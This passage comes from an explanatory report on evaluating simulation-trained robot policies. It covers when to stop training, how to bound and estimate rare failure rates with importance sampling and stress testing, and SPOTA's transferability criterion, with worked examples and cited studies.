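The same study shows that policies can transfer very well after a large amount of simulated training. Truong and colleagues also trained policies in a much simpler simulator, which moves the robot directly to its next position without computing any leg movements. It runs so fast that these policies got about ten times as much experience as those trained with detailed physics. The policies from the simpler simulator succeeded in all 15 trials on a real Spot, where the robot's own controller handled the legs. The others succeeded in 40% or about 67% of trials, depending on the simulator. The simpler simulator gave policies fewer physical errors to exploit, so the amount of training may matter less than the errors a policy can overfit to.

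Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) stop training at a plateau as part of their method in *Beyond Imitation*. They trained a large pretrained model with reinforcement learning in simulation and periodically tested checkpoints on a real arm. In both tasks they examined, picking up objects and opening a drawer, real success generally rose with simulated success. They took this as support for choosing a checkpoint once simulated success has converged, although they note that the match is imperfect.

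But the training also penalized departures from real human demonstrations, which kept the policy close to behavior that works on the real arm. Removing this penalty from the reinforcement-learning stage substantially reduced real-world success on the pick-and-place task. When real data was also removed from the earlier stage, the success rate was 6.3%, compared with 81.3% for the full method. A plateau may therefore be a better guide for policies that keep learning from real data than for those trained entirely in simulation.

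Settling quickly can be a bad sign. *Bi-Manual Manipulation and Attachment via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared training with and without realistic motor limits and sensor noise. On a task where two arms had to connect two parts, policies trained without these features passed 90% simulated success after 280 million steps, while those trained with them took 1.8 billion. The faster-learning policies were less robust and transferred poorly to real robots. A team that stopped training at the first plateau would have approved these worse policies sooner.

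Overfitting can also go unnoticed as long as all the tests are simulated. *Learning to Fold* (2026), by the winner of the online round of a 2026 cloth-folding competition, reports that a model trained only in simulation had picked up fine details of how the simulator draws and encodes images. This caused no trouble in the simulated round, but the real round required heavy variation of the training images.

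Too much simulated training can also make a policy a poor starting point for further learning. In *Sim-and-Real Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2023) trained a suction arm in simulation, then continued training with three simulated arms and one real arm learning together. The real arm learned best when joint training began from a policy with 50% simulated success. It did worse when the starting policy had reached 70% or 90%, possibly because such a policy is already close to the simulator's optimum and takes longer to move away from it. This finding does not apply to a team that plans to deploy the policy without further training.

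### Rules based on stability or variance

Some published rules come close to using score variance. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. Among other rules, it tests a "patience" rule, which stops when the robot has arrived at the same policy several times in a row. Like a flat training curve, this shows that training has settled but doesn't show whether one policy's scores are consistent.

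*Simulation-Aided Policy Tuning for Black-Box Robot Learning* (2024) decides between simulated and real trials using the variance of its estimate of which change would improve the policy. With a simulator, the method needed less than half as many real trials to reach 80% of the maximum reward. A policy tuned with 200 simulated trials and no real ones did not perform well on the real robot.

No published experiment appears to have used the variance of simulated trial scores to decide when to stop training and then tested the resulting policy on hardware. The rule may work, but the evidence so far comes from related measures, and the swarm experiment gives a reason to doubt that training must settle before it produces the policy that performs best on hardware.

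### How to test score variance directly

Researchers could test the rule by training several runs with different seeds on the same fixed data, so that longer training doesn't also mean more data. They would continue each run well past its plateau and run 100 simulated trials at every saved checkpoint, the number that *RoboStep* (2026) uses before its real tests. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation would then probably be between 0.88 and 1.16 times the measured one.

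Before any real trials, the researchers would write down the rules to compare. One would stop training when the standard deviation falls below a set value and the average is high enough to exclude policies that fail every time. Others could stop when the average levels off, when an ensemble agrees, or after a fixed amount of training. Thresholds should come from separate training runs.

The real trials would cover the checkpoint that each rule selects, plus one from much earlier and one from much later. All the checkpoints should be tested from the same starting positions. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) does this by drawing the positions in simulation and rendering them from the real camera's viewpoint. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* also uses the same random seed for each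 real trial and its simulated counterpart. The checkpoints should run in random order, with an operator who doesn't know which one is running. Trials should last a fixed time, so that an early finish cannot hide differences between good policies, and a graded score would also help.

The fabric study's figures give an idea of how many real trials this would take. At iteration 200, the standard deviation of a single trial was about 0.096. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.057 between two policies, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need

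$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=15.7\times\left(\frac{0.096}{0.057}\right)^2\approx 45$$

real trials of each policy, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one trial and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The fabric study had four. The 30 real trials per task and policy in *RoboStep* would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.07.

Those numbers apply to a comparison of two particular policies. A comparison of two stopping rules also has to allow for differences between training runs. With $K$ runs and $m$ matched pairs of real trials per run, the variance of the average difference between the rules is

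$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{pair}}^2}{Km}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ measures how much the true difference varies from one training run to another, and $\sigma_{\text{pair}}$ measures how much it varies between matched pairs of trials within a run. More trials per run reduce only the second term. Suppose $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 0.05 and $\sigma_{\text{pair}}$ is 0.136, the value two independent trials with the fabric study's spread would give. With 120 pairs of trials, four training runs of 30 pairs each give a standard error of 0.028, while 30 runs of four pairs each give 0.015. Extra training runs take mainly computing time, so adding them is usually an easier way to gain precision than adding trials.

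The analysis should also compare checkpoints with similar average scores in simulation to test whether those with less variable scores do better on the real robot. If they don't, the variance rule is only an indirect way of detecting a plateau in the average.

The team with the invented arm could run a small version of this test on its own policy by saving the checkpoint at which the standard deviation first fell to 1.5, training for twice as long, and running both versions from the same 30 starting positions on the real arm under supervision. If the later version scored clearly lower, that would suggest the extra training had done harm. A similar score wouldn't show whether the variance rule had picked a good moment to stop, because an earlier checkpoint might have done just as well.

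## Finding rare failures in simulation

A policy can score almost the same in every trial that a team runs and still have a failure that the team has never seen. Suppose the invented arm crashes once in every 1,000 simulated trials and scores 0 when it does. In the other 999 trials, its scores still average 96 with a standard deviation of 1.5. With a failure rate of $p=0.001$, the variance over all trials is

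$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{(1-p)\times 1.5^2}_{\text{ordinary spread}}+\underbrace{p(1-p)\times 96^2}_{\text{crashes}}\approx 2.25+9.21=11.46$$

The true standard deviation is therefore about 3.4, and one trial in a thousand accounts for 80% of the variance.

If an arm crashes once in a thousand placements, a sample of fifty trials will rarely include a crash. The chance that none of them crashes is $0.999^{50}$, or 95%, and the team then measures a standard deviation of about 1.5. A single crash raises the measured value to about 13.7, so hardly any fifty-trial sample gives a figure near the true value of 3.4. The average doesn't help either, because the crashes lower it by only 0.1, half its standard error. Yet at 10,000 placements a month, this arm would crash about ten times.

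### What a clean record rules out

Trials without a failure do put a limit on the failure rate. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate $p_u$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p_u)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

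Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it is accurate once $n$ is above about 30.

For the arm's fifty clean trials, the bound on the failure rate is 5.8%, so the team cannot rule out about 580 collisions a month. The true rate may be far lower, but fifty trials are too few to show it.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a month at that rate |
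|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 50 | 580 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 |

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to 1.6 in 10,000, and the team would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to get back below 1 in 10,000. If the team retrains the policy to fix that failure, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different policy.

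The bound also doesn't hold if the team repeats a test until it shows no failures. At a failure rate of 5.8%, a single fifty-trial test has a 5% chance of showing no failures. If the team runs ten such tests, the chance that at least one shows no failures is 40%.

Running 30,000 trials is often feasible in simulation. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a framework for testing robot policies before deployment, ran that many pick-and-place trials on one graphics card in under 14 hours. The invented arm would need three months of full production to make 30,000 real placements. Most teams can therefore get a bound this tight only from simulation, and it limits only how often the simulated arm fails under the conditions the simulator samples. If the simulator never samples an oily part, 30,000 trials without a failure provide no information about oily parts.

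A policy that does well in one simulator can fail completely in another. Kim fine-tuned GR00T N1.6, a large pretrained robot policy, for one benchmark, where it succeeded in 97.65% of trials. The same checkpoint succeeded in none of 68 industrial scenarios in a different simulator. Those scenarios also had different objects, layouts and cameras, so the change in physics and graphics may not explain the whole drop.

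A zero-failure requirement can be weak when the test is short. To pass *ROBOGATE*, a policy must have no collisions in the 68 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were random draws from the conditions of use, a result with no collisions would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 4.3%.

### Importance sampling

Estimating the failure rate itself takes many more trials than putting a limit on it. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated four-legged robot that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 trials on uneven ground. At that rate, it takes about 2,800 trials to see one failure and about 280,000 to see a hundred. The relative error of the estimate (its standard error divided by the rate) is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures, so it is about 10% with 100 failures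 and 45% with five.

Importance sampling produces more failures from the same number of trials. The team draws risky conditions more often than they occur in use, and then corrects for having done so. It first writes down how often each condition $s$ occurs in normal use, $P(s)$. It then chooses a second distribution, $q(s)$, with more of the risky conditions, and runs $n$ trials under conditions drawn from $q$. Each failure counts as a weight $w$ instead of as 1:

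$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(s_i)\,f_i,\qquad w(s)=\frac{P(s)}{q(s)}$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if trial $i$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. If $q$ makes a condition ten times as common as it is in normal use, each failure in that condition counts as a tenth of a failure. On average, the estimate then equals the failure rate in normal use.

Suppose the tray is slippery in 0.1% of the invented arm's trials, and the arm fails in half of those trials and in no others. The true failure rate is then 0.05%, or five failures a month. With plain sampling, 10,000 trials contain about ten slippery trays and five failures. If the team instead makes the tray slippery in half of 1,000 trials, it gets about 250 failures, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.

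| | Plain sampling | Slippery half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected slippery trials | 10 | 500 |
| Expected failures | 5 | 250 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.002 |
| Average estimate of the failure rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Relative error | 45% | 5.5% |

The relative error depends on how much a single trial's contribution varies and on the number of trials. In plain sampling, a trial contributes 1 with probability 0.0005, so the relative error over 10,000 trials is $\sqrt{0.9995/(10{,}000\times 0.0005)}$, or 45%. In the weighted version, a trial contributes 0.002 with probability 0.25, so the relative error over 1,000 trials is $\sqrt{0.75/(1{,}000\times 0.25)}$, or 5.5%. Plain sampling would need about 670,000 trials to reach 5.5%.

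Without weighting, the 250 failures in 1,000 trials of the second test would give a failure rate of 25%, which is 500 times too high. To weight the results, the team must record the probability with which it drew each condition.

### What the weights cannot correct

The 0.1% figure for slippery trays is an input, so simulation cannot show whether it is correct. If trays are really slippery 0.3% of the time, the estimate will be three times too low, and running more trials will only make it look more precise. Engineers typically set such frequencies from real-world data or expert knowledge (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). The true distribution of situations a robot will meet is not explicitly known (Khor and Weng, 2025, *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*).

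The method can also miss failures that the team did not suspect. Suppose the arm also fails once in every 5,000 trials on a dry tray, which brings the true total failure rate to 0.07%. The weighted test contains only 500 dry trials, so there is a 90% chance that none of them fails. The team would then report a rate of 0.05% with a relative error of 5.5%, when the true rate is 40% higher. If one dry trial did fail, its weight would be about 2, and it would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, four times as much as all the slippery failures together.

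In the worst case, $q$ leaves out a condition completely. The estimate is then too low if the policy can fail there, because no weight can restore a failure that the simulator never had a chance to produce. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, avoid this by always mixing in some ordinary trials:

$$q(s)=\alpha\,q_{\text{risky}}(s)+(1-\alpha)\,P(s),\qquad w(s)\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

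With probability $\alpha$ the program draws from the risky conditions, and otherwise it draws as in normal use. Every condition that occurs in use can therefore still appear, and no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. The invented team's test uses this kind of mixture with $\alpha$ just under one half, so the largest weight is about 2.

Dietrich and colleagues also point out that the usual bounds for counts of failures, which include the zero-failure bound, do not apply to weighted trials. They derive a replacement that holds with probability at least $1-\beta$:

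$$p\;\le\;\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}\,w_{\max}$$

where $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted outcomes and $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. For the arm's 1,000 weighted trials, with $\beta=0.05$, the bound is 1.8%, although the estimate is 0.05%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the last term, which allows for failures among the 500 or so dry trials that the test may have missed. Ten thousand plain trials with five failures would give a much tighter bound of about 0.1%. So if the team knows that the arm fails only on slippery trays, 1,000 weighted trials are enough to estimate the rate well. If it wants a guarantee that also covers unknown failures, it still needs many ordinary trials.

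With enough trials, the weighted bound becomes tighter than the ordinary one. Dietrich and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor that left its permitted height range in about 1.37% of trials. After a million trials, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the ordinary one was 1.43%. The gain was modest, partly because some failures fell outside the region their program had marked as risky.

He and colleagues used importance sampling to find much rarer failures. They trained a small network on the outcomes of earlier trials to predict which ground would make the robot fail, then sampled risky ground more often. In about 120,000 weighted trials, the original policy failed at least 681 times, whereas plain sampling would have produced about 43 failures. Using the same method, they estimated their improved system's failure rate at 1.5 in 10,000, less than half the original rate. However, the improved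 system failed in 335 trials that the original policy had passed, so it was not safer in every situation.

Uneven weights reduce the value of each trial. In a test with a physical arm, He and colleagues ran 50 weighted trials but calculated an effective sample size of only about 12, because a few trials with large weights dominated the average.

### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling requires some idea of which conditions are risky. Adaptive stress testing searches for these conditions with a second program, trained by reinforcement learning to make the system fail (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018, *Adaptive Stress Testing*). The policy under test stays fixed while the second program controls the disturbances around it.

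For the invented arm, a disturbance could be an error in the camera's estimate of the part's position, a small slip in the grip or a delay in a command. At every time step, the search program chooses the disturbances, the simulator advances, and the search program receives a reward. Over thousands of trials, it learns which sequences of disturbances lead to a high total reward. In the formulation by Lee and colleagues, the reward is

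$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the trial ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

The bonus $R_E$ rewards the program for finding a failure. The miss distance $d$ measures how close a trial came to failure, for example the smallest gap between the gripper and the tray wall. Without $d$, the program couldn't tell from safe trials whether it was getting closer to a failure. The last term is the logarithm of how likely the disturbance $x$ is in the current state $s$. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so among sequences that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest total.

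The likelihood term matters because a strong enough disturbance can make almost any system fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane too late for any driver to avoid it. A search that rewarded only failures would return many such cases.

Suppose the arm makes a part miss its slot whenever the camera's errors add up to four standard deviations in one direction. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, an error of $z$ standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by $z^2/2$ compared with no error. A single error of four standard deviations therefore lowers it by 8, while four errors of one standard deviation lower it by 2 in total. The four small errors have about 400 times the likelihood of the single large one, so the search would favour them. The team would learn that the arm needs protection against slow drift more than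 against a sudden glitch.

The method doesn't need access to the simulator's inner workings. Many simulators draw their disturbances from a random-number generator, so the search program can choose the generator's seeds instead of the disturbances. The simulator must still report how likely each step was, how close the trial came to a failure and whether one occurred. The team can replay any failure exactly by reusing its seeds, if the simulator gives the same result on identical runs.

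Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions. They looked for the most likely ways two or three aircraft could nearly collide and reported their findings to the developers. They also ran the search on ACAS X alongside the older system it was meant to replace, rewarding cases in which only ACAS X failed. After retraining a policy, a robotics team could use the same approach to look for situations that the old policy handled and the new one does not.

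### Sampling near the boundary

Another way to search is to look for the boundary between conditions in which the policy succeeds and those in which it fails. A trial is most informative near this boundary, where the policy succeeds about half the time and the outcome is hardest to predict. One more trial adds little where the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

Dietrich and colleagues find the boundary with a statistical model that predicts whether a trial from each starting state will fail and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. After each simulated trial, they update the model and usually choose a next starting state where the prediction is uncertain and close to the threshold between failure and success. Occasionally they choose one at random so that the search doesn't concentrate on one part of the boundary. The predicted failure region then becomes the risky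 part of the mixture for importance sampling.

Kim used a simpler, two-stage method. In the first stage, Kim ran 10,000 simulated trials of a scripted pick-and-place controller, not a learned policy, on each of two arms, a Franka Panda with a two-fingered gripper and a UR5e with a suction gripper. For the Franka, Kim varied eight conditions, including the object's friction, mass, size and shape, the number of obstacles and the error in the arm's joint positions. For continuous quantities, Kim used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into equal slices and takes one value from every slice.

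After the first stage, a program divided the range of each continuous quantity into ten bins and kept the bins in which the Franka had succeeded in 30% to 70% of trials. The second stage ran another 10,000 Franka trials within the remaining ranges and reserved 30% of them for slippery objects of half a kilogram or more. Kim then used all 20,000 Franka trials to fit a model that predicts the risk of failure.

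The suction arm succeeded in 74.3% of first-stage trials and the Franka in 33.3%. In the second stage, the Franka's success rate rose to 63.9%. The risk model's AUC rose from 0.754 with first-stage data to 0.780 with both stages. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. Kim also derived a formula for the friction $\mu^*$ at which the Franka succeeds half the time with an object of mass $m$ kilograms:

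$$\mu^*(m)=\frac{1.469+0.419m}{3.691-1.400m}$$

This gives 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg one. Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which does not match the formula. A team can use such a curve to see which parts to keep away from the arm, but it needs a stricter limit than the curve. Kim suggests a minimum friction of 0.49, where the success rate crosses 50%, so an arm working at that limit would still fail about half the time.

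The gain in AUC is small, and it may not come from sampling near the boundary. The combined model was trained on twice as many Franka trials, and the two AUC figures were computed on different sets of trials. The targeting was also imprecise, since only 31% of second-stage trials fell in the zone where success was between 30% and 70%. One likely reason is that the program selected a range for each quantity separately, whereas failure depended on combinations, such as low friction with high mass.

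The larger problem with applying *ROBOGATE* to rare failures is that it studied common ones. Two-thirds of the Franka's first-stage trials failed, so the boundary was easy to find. If the invented team sampled conditions as often as they occur in use, 10,000 trials would contain about five failures, and no bin of 1,000 trials would have a success rate anywhere near 70%. Sampling evenly across the possible friction values would work better, because slippery trays would appear far more often than they do in use. But the overall failure rate would then no longer describe normal use. Similarly, the Franka's 33.3% success rate doesn't predict how it would do in a factory whose parts are mostly light and easy to grip.

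Kim also notes that the study covers only one task, varies conditions independently even when they are linked (as size and mass usually are), and has not yet compared the simulated boundaries with those of a real arm. Kim plans 500 real trials to make that comparison.

### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

The share of a search's tests that make a policy fail measures how good the search is, and it can be high even for a policy that rarely fails in use. *VLAMotor* (2026) generated difficult situations for three vision-language-action models, which are policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. Of the 1,200 generated tests, 1,108 (92%) made a policy fail. This figure doesn't measure how often the policies would fail in situations drawn at random from normal use, and a better search would raise it without any change in the policies.

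A search may also return many versions of the same failure. Delecki and colleagues observe that methods for finding failures tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. Adaptive stress testing returns the likelihood of one sequence of disturbances, while the failure rate is the combined probability of all sequences that end in failure. If the arm can crash in a hundred ways, the most likely one may account for only a small part of the total. A search that finds no failures doesn't put a bound on the failure rate either. Lee and colleagues note that such methods generally cannot prove a system has no failures, and the zero-failure formula does not apply because the search did not draw its trials at random from normal use.

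To turn a search into an estimate, Delecki and colleagues combine it with importance sampling. Their program learns which disturbances to favour in each state and records how much more likely it has made them. Because a trial has many time steps, its weight is a product:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{d(x_t\mid s_t)}{q(x_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $d$ is the normal probability of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$, and $q$ is the probability that the program used. In one test, a controller had to keep a pendulum upright against random pushes. None of 200 ordinary trials failed. After learning, the program mostly pushed the pendulum in the direction in which it already leaned, and its 200 trials included failures on both sides.

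Such products can vary enormously in long trials. If the ratio is 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the weight is about 0.00003, and if it is 1.1, the weight is about 14,000. A few trials can then dominate the estimate, which is why long tasks need a carefully chosen $q$.

A team may not need such a method if the search finds a condition whose frequency the team can measure. If adaptive stress testing shows that the invented arm crashes on slippery trays, the team can check how often trays in the workshop are slippery, put that frequency into the weights and run the 1,000-trial test. It should not choose between policies by counting their failures in the search because, as Khor and Weng warn, a policy that withstands adversarial tests does not reliably do well in ordinary real conditions.

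### Failures the simulator cannot produce

All these methods search only among situations that the simulator can represent. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, measured how much this can matter. They tested a small rover that steers along a track using a neural network and a camera. A search program added patches of noise to the camera image to find small patterns that would change the steering. The researchers then tried 60 of these patterns on the physical rover and compared each result with two simulated runs.

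| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

When a pattern made the simulated rover leave the track, the real one also left it in 58 of 61 comparisons, so a failure found in simulation was worth taking seriously. Success in simulation was much weaker evidence. When the simulated rover stayed on the track, the real one still left it in 28 of 59 comparisons (47%). Overall, the simulator missed 28 of the 86 real failures, or about a third.

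Some of the missed failures may come from differences between the tracks rather than errors in the simulator's physics or images. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left the rover less room to recover. The 120 comparisons come from only 60 patterns, so they are not independent. Because a search produced the patterns, the 47% is not an estimate of how often the rover would fail with an undisturbed camera.

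Ordinary test conditions can reveal the same one-sided pattern. In *SO-101 Bench*, 67 matched pairs of simulated and real trials had different outcomes. The policy succeeded in simulation but failed on the real arm in 57 of them, and the reverse happened in 10. One cause was a plastic bin that was much lighter in reality than in the simulator, so the real arm could easily push it out of place. One policy put an object in the bin in 9 out of 9 simulated trials but only 3 out of 9 real ones. A search might have found this problem if it had varied the bin's mass, but not if it had varied only object positions, however many trials it ran.

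Adding a quantity to the search helps only if the simulator can model its effects. If the simulator leaves out the cable on the invented arm's wrist, neither 30,000 trials nor a stress test will produce a snag. The team can list the physical effects it knows are missing, and either add each one to the simulator or provoke it deliberately on the real arm. Evidence about effects nobody has thought of has to come from supervised use of the real arm.

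## Testing whether performance holds when the simulator changes

Every simulated trial uses particular values for quantities such as the tray's friction, the weight of the parts and the delay between camera and motor. A team that never changes those values learns nothing about how the policy would score with others. To find out, the team has to change the simulator and run the same policy again without retraining it.

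The law of total variance gives the size of what repetition in one setting can miss. Let $\xi$ be a simulator setting, meaning one complete set of such values. As with starting states, the variance of the scores splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(x\mid \xi)\big]}_{\text{average variance within a setting}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x\mid \xi]\big)}_{\text{variance of the averages between settings}}$$

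A score's difference from the overall mean is its difference from its setting's mean, plus the difference between that setting's mean and the overall mean. Squaring this sum and averaging over all scores gives the two terms. The cross term is zero because, within each setting, the scores' differences from the setting's mean average zero.

Suppose the team with the invented arm tests three equally likely friction levels, and the arm averages 96, 94 and 62, each with a standard deviation of 1.5. The overall mean is 84, and the variance is

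$$\sigma^2=1.5^2+\frac{(96-84)^2+(94-84)^2+(62-84)^2}{3}\approx 2.25+242.67=244.9$$

The standard deviation is therefore about 15.6, ten times what the team measured at the first friction level. However many trials the team repeats at that level, it will measure only the variance of 2.25, which is less than 1% of the total variance.

How a team spreads its trials across settings also matters. If it draws settings at random from a family with these two variances, one trial in each of 50 settings gives the overall mean a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 7.0 points for ten trials in each of five settings. But with one trial per setting, the team cannot estimate the two variances separately, so a reasonable compromise is two trials in each of 25 settings, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points.

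The overall mean is 84 if all three friction levels are equally common. If only 1% of trays were slippery and the rest were split evenly between the other two levels, the mean would be 94.7. The average on slippery trays would still be 62, so the team should look at the score for each setting as well as the overall mean.

Neither term of the formula accounts for an effect that is missing from every simulator setting. Valassakis and colleagues tested policies for a real Sawyer arm that had to reach a point or push a puck to a target. In simulation, they tested each policy under the same kind of variation it was trained on.

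| Simulator used for training and testing | Reaching: simulated | Reaching: real | Pushing: simulated | Pushing: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed setting | 100% | 19% | 100% | 19% |
| Randomized parameters | 99% | 62% | 55% | 33% |
| One fixed setting plus random forces | 100% | 86% | 100% | 81% |

In the fixed simulator setting, the policies succeeded every time, but they failed in four out of five real trials. Randomizing the parameters helped on the real arm, but the 99% success rate across randomized settings was still 37 points higher than the real success rate on the reaching task. Each simulated figure comes from 150 trials and each real one from 21.

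### Simulation optimization bias

Training across randomized simulator settings can cover only a finite number of them, and the policy may overfit to those. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters designed the stopping rule of SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment) to address this problem.

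Write $J(\theta)$ for the average score of policy $\theta$ over the whole family of settings, and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ for its average over $n$ settings drawn at random. The simulation optimization bias is

$$b_n=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big]-\max_\theta J(\theta)\;\ge\;0$$

Let $\theta^*$ be the policy with the highest average score, $J(\theta^*)$, over the whole family of simulator settings. On any sample of settings, the policy that does best scores at least as high as $\theta^*$ does. Averaged over all possible samples, $\theta^*$ scores exactly $J(\theta^*)$, so the gap between the average score of the policies that do best on their samples and $J(\theta^*)$ cannot be negative.

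Suppose the invented arm can learn only two grips. A firm grip scores 100 on dry parts and 60 on oily ones, and a soft grip does the reverse. If dry and oily parts are equally common, both grips average 80. An arm trained in one randomly chosen setting learns the grip that suits it and scores 100 there, which is 20 points above its overall average. This bias averages 10 points with two random settings and 7.5 with four. Muratore and colleagues prove that, in general, the bias never grows as the number of settings rises.

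*Quantifying the Transferability of Sim-to-Real Control Policies* (2019), a post about the method on the robotics blog sim2realai, describes this bias as guaranteeing a loss of performance on the real system. That follows only if the real system behaves like another draw from the same family of simulators, and the bias can be zero even when the whole family misrepresents the real system.

The bias is impossible to compute directly, so SPOTA uses a related quantity, the optimality gap. This is the amount by which a candidate policy $\theta_c$ falls short of the best policy for the whole family:

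$$G(\theta_c)=\max_\theta J(\theta)-J(\theta_c)$$

To estimate the gap, SPOTA draws $n$ fresh settings and compares the candidate with the best policy for those settings alone. That comparison policy has the advantage of fitting the sample, so the estimate tends to be too high. On average it exceeds the true gap by exactly the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat G_n(\theta_c)\big]=G(\theta_c)+b_n$$

Since neither term on the right can be negative, a small expected estimate means that both are small.

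### How SPOTA decides when to stop

In each round, the program goes through five steps:

1. It trains a candidate policy in a number of random settings, five in the first round.
2. It draws fresh settings, at first just one, and continues training a copy of the candidate in those alone. The result is a reference policy, which stands in for the best possible policy there. It makes 20 reference policies this way.
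3. It runs the candidate and each reference policy in the reference's settings, from the same starting states and with the same sensor noise, and records how far the reference's average score is ahead.
4. If the candidate is ahead instead, the program looks for another reference policy that beats it in that setting. If there is none, it records a difference of zero.
5. It computes an upper confidence bound on the average difference. If the bound is at or below a chosen threshold $\beta$, training stops. Otherwise, the next round uses more settings.

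The bound comes from the bootstrap, a method that estimates sampling error by resampling the data. The program draws a new list of the same length from the recorded differences, with repeats allowed, and takes its mean. After 1,000 repetitions it finds the 5th percentile of these means, $Q_{0.05}$, and calculates

$$\bar G^{U}=2\bar G-Q_{0.05}$$

where $\bar G$ is the mean of the original differences. Suppose the invented arm's reference policies are ahead by 4 points on average, and the 5th percentile is 2.5. The percentile lies 1.5 below the mean, so the bound lies 1.5 above it, at 5.5. With a threshold of 5, the team would need another round.

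Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two machines. The Ball-Balancer tilts a plate to bring a ball to its centre, and the cart-pole moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Each time step was worth at most one point. For the Ball-Balancer, the threshold was 50 points and training stopped at a bound of 46. For the cart-pole, the threshold was 60 and training stopped at 55.

The comparison policies, trained with the standard algorithm PPO in a single simulator that used the manufacturer's values, solved the simulated tasks. But on the real machines, they failed in 38 of 40 Ball-Balancer trials and all 10 cart-pole trials. Policies from SPOTA and EPOpt worked in most cases over the same number of real trials on each machine. EPOpt also trains in randomized simulators but concentrates on the worst results.

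Muratore and colleagues could have foreseen problems with the PPO policies from further tests in simulation. When they varied one quantity at a time, the PPO policies lost performance sooner than the others as the ball's mass, the ball's friction or the cart-pole's control delay changed. The methods did not differ when the radius of a gear on the cart-pole's motor changed.

Training in a single setting does not always fail this badly. According to sim2realai, PPO can learn the ball task in a single simulator if engineers first estimate its parameters carefully, though the policy remains sensitive to changes such as a different ball. The same post says that tuning a simple conventional controller on the real machine could also solve the task.

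### Weaknesses of the SPOTA criterion

SPOTA's bound assumes that the real machine lies within the randomized family, which Muratore and colleagues say nobody can guarantee. Their cart-pole may have fallen outside it. All the policies showed a larger sim-to-real gap on the cart-pole than on the Ball-Balancer, and the researchers suspect the cause was effects missing from the simulator, such as wear on a plastic gear.

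The bound also depends on the reference policies being close to optimal. If the training algorithm gets stuck, the reference policies will be no better than the candidate, and the measured gap will be small even if the candidate is poor. In the experiments, the candidate beat its reference policies more often as training went on. Muratore and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of settings, which makes the candidate and the reference policies more alike.

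Even when the gap is measured perfectly, it compares the candidate only with other policies, not with the requirement. If no policy for the invented arm can score above 62 on slippery trays, a candidate that scores 62 there matches the best reference policies. Its gap is zero, so training can stop even though the team should not deploy the policy on slippery trays. The gap is also an average over settings, so a policy can meet a bound of 5 points by matching the reference in nine settings out of ten and trailing by 50 points in the tenth.

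The 95% confidence level applies to a single round. Repeating rounds until the bound falls below the threshold lowers that confidence, just as repeating a zero-failure test does.

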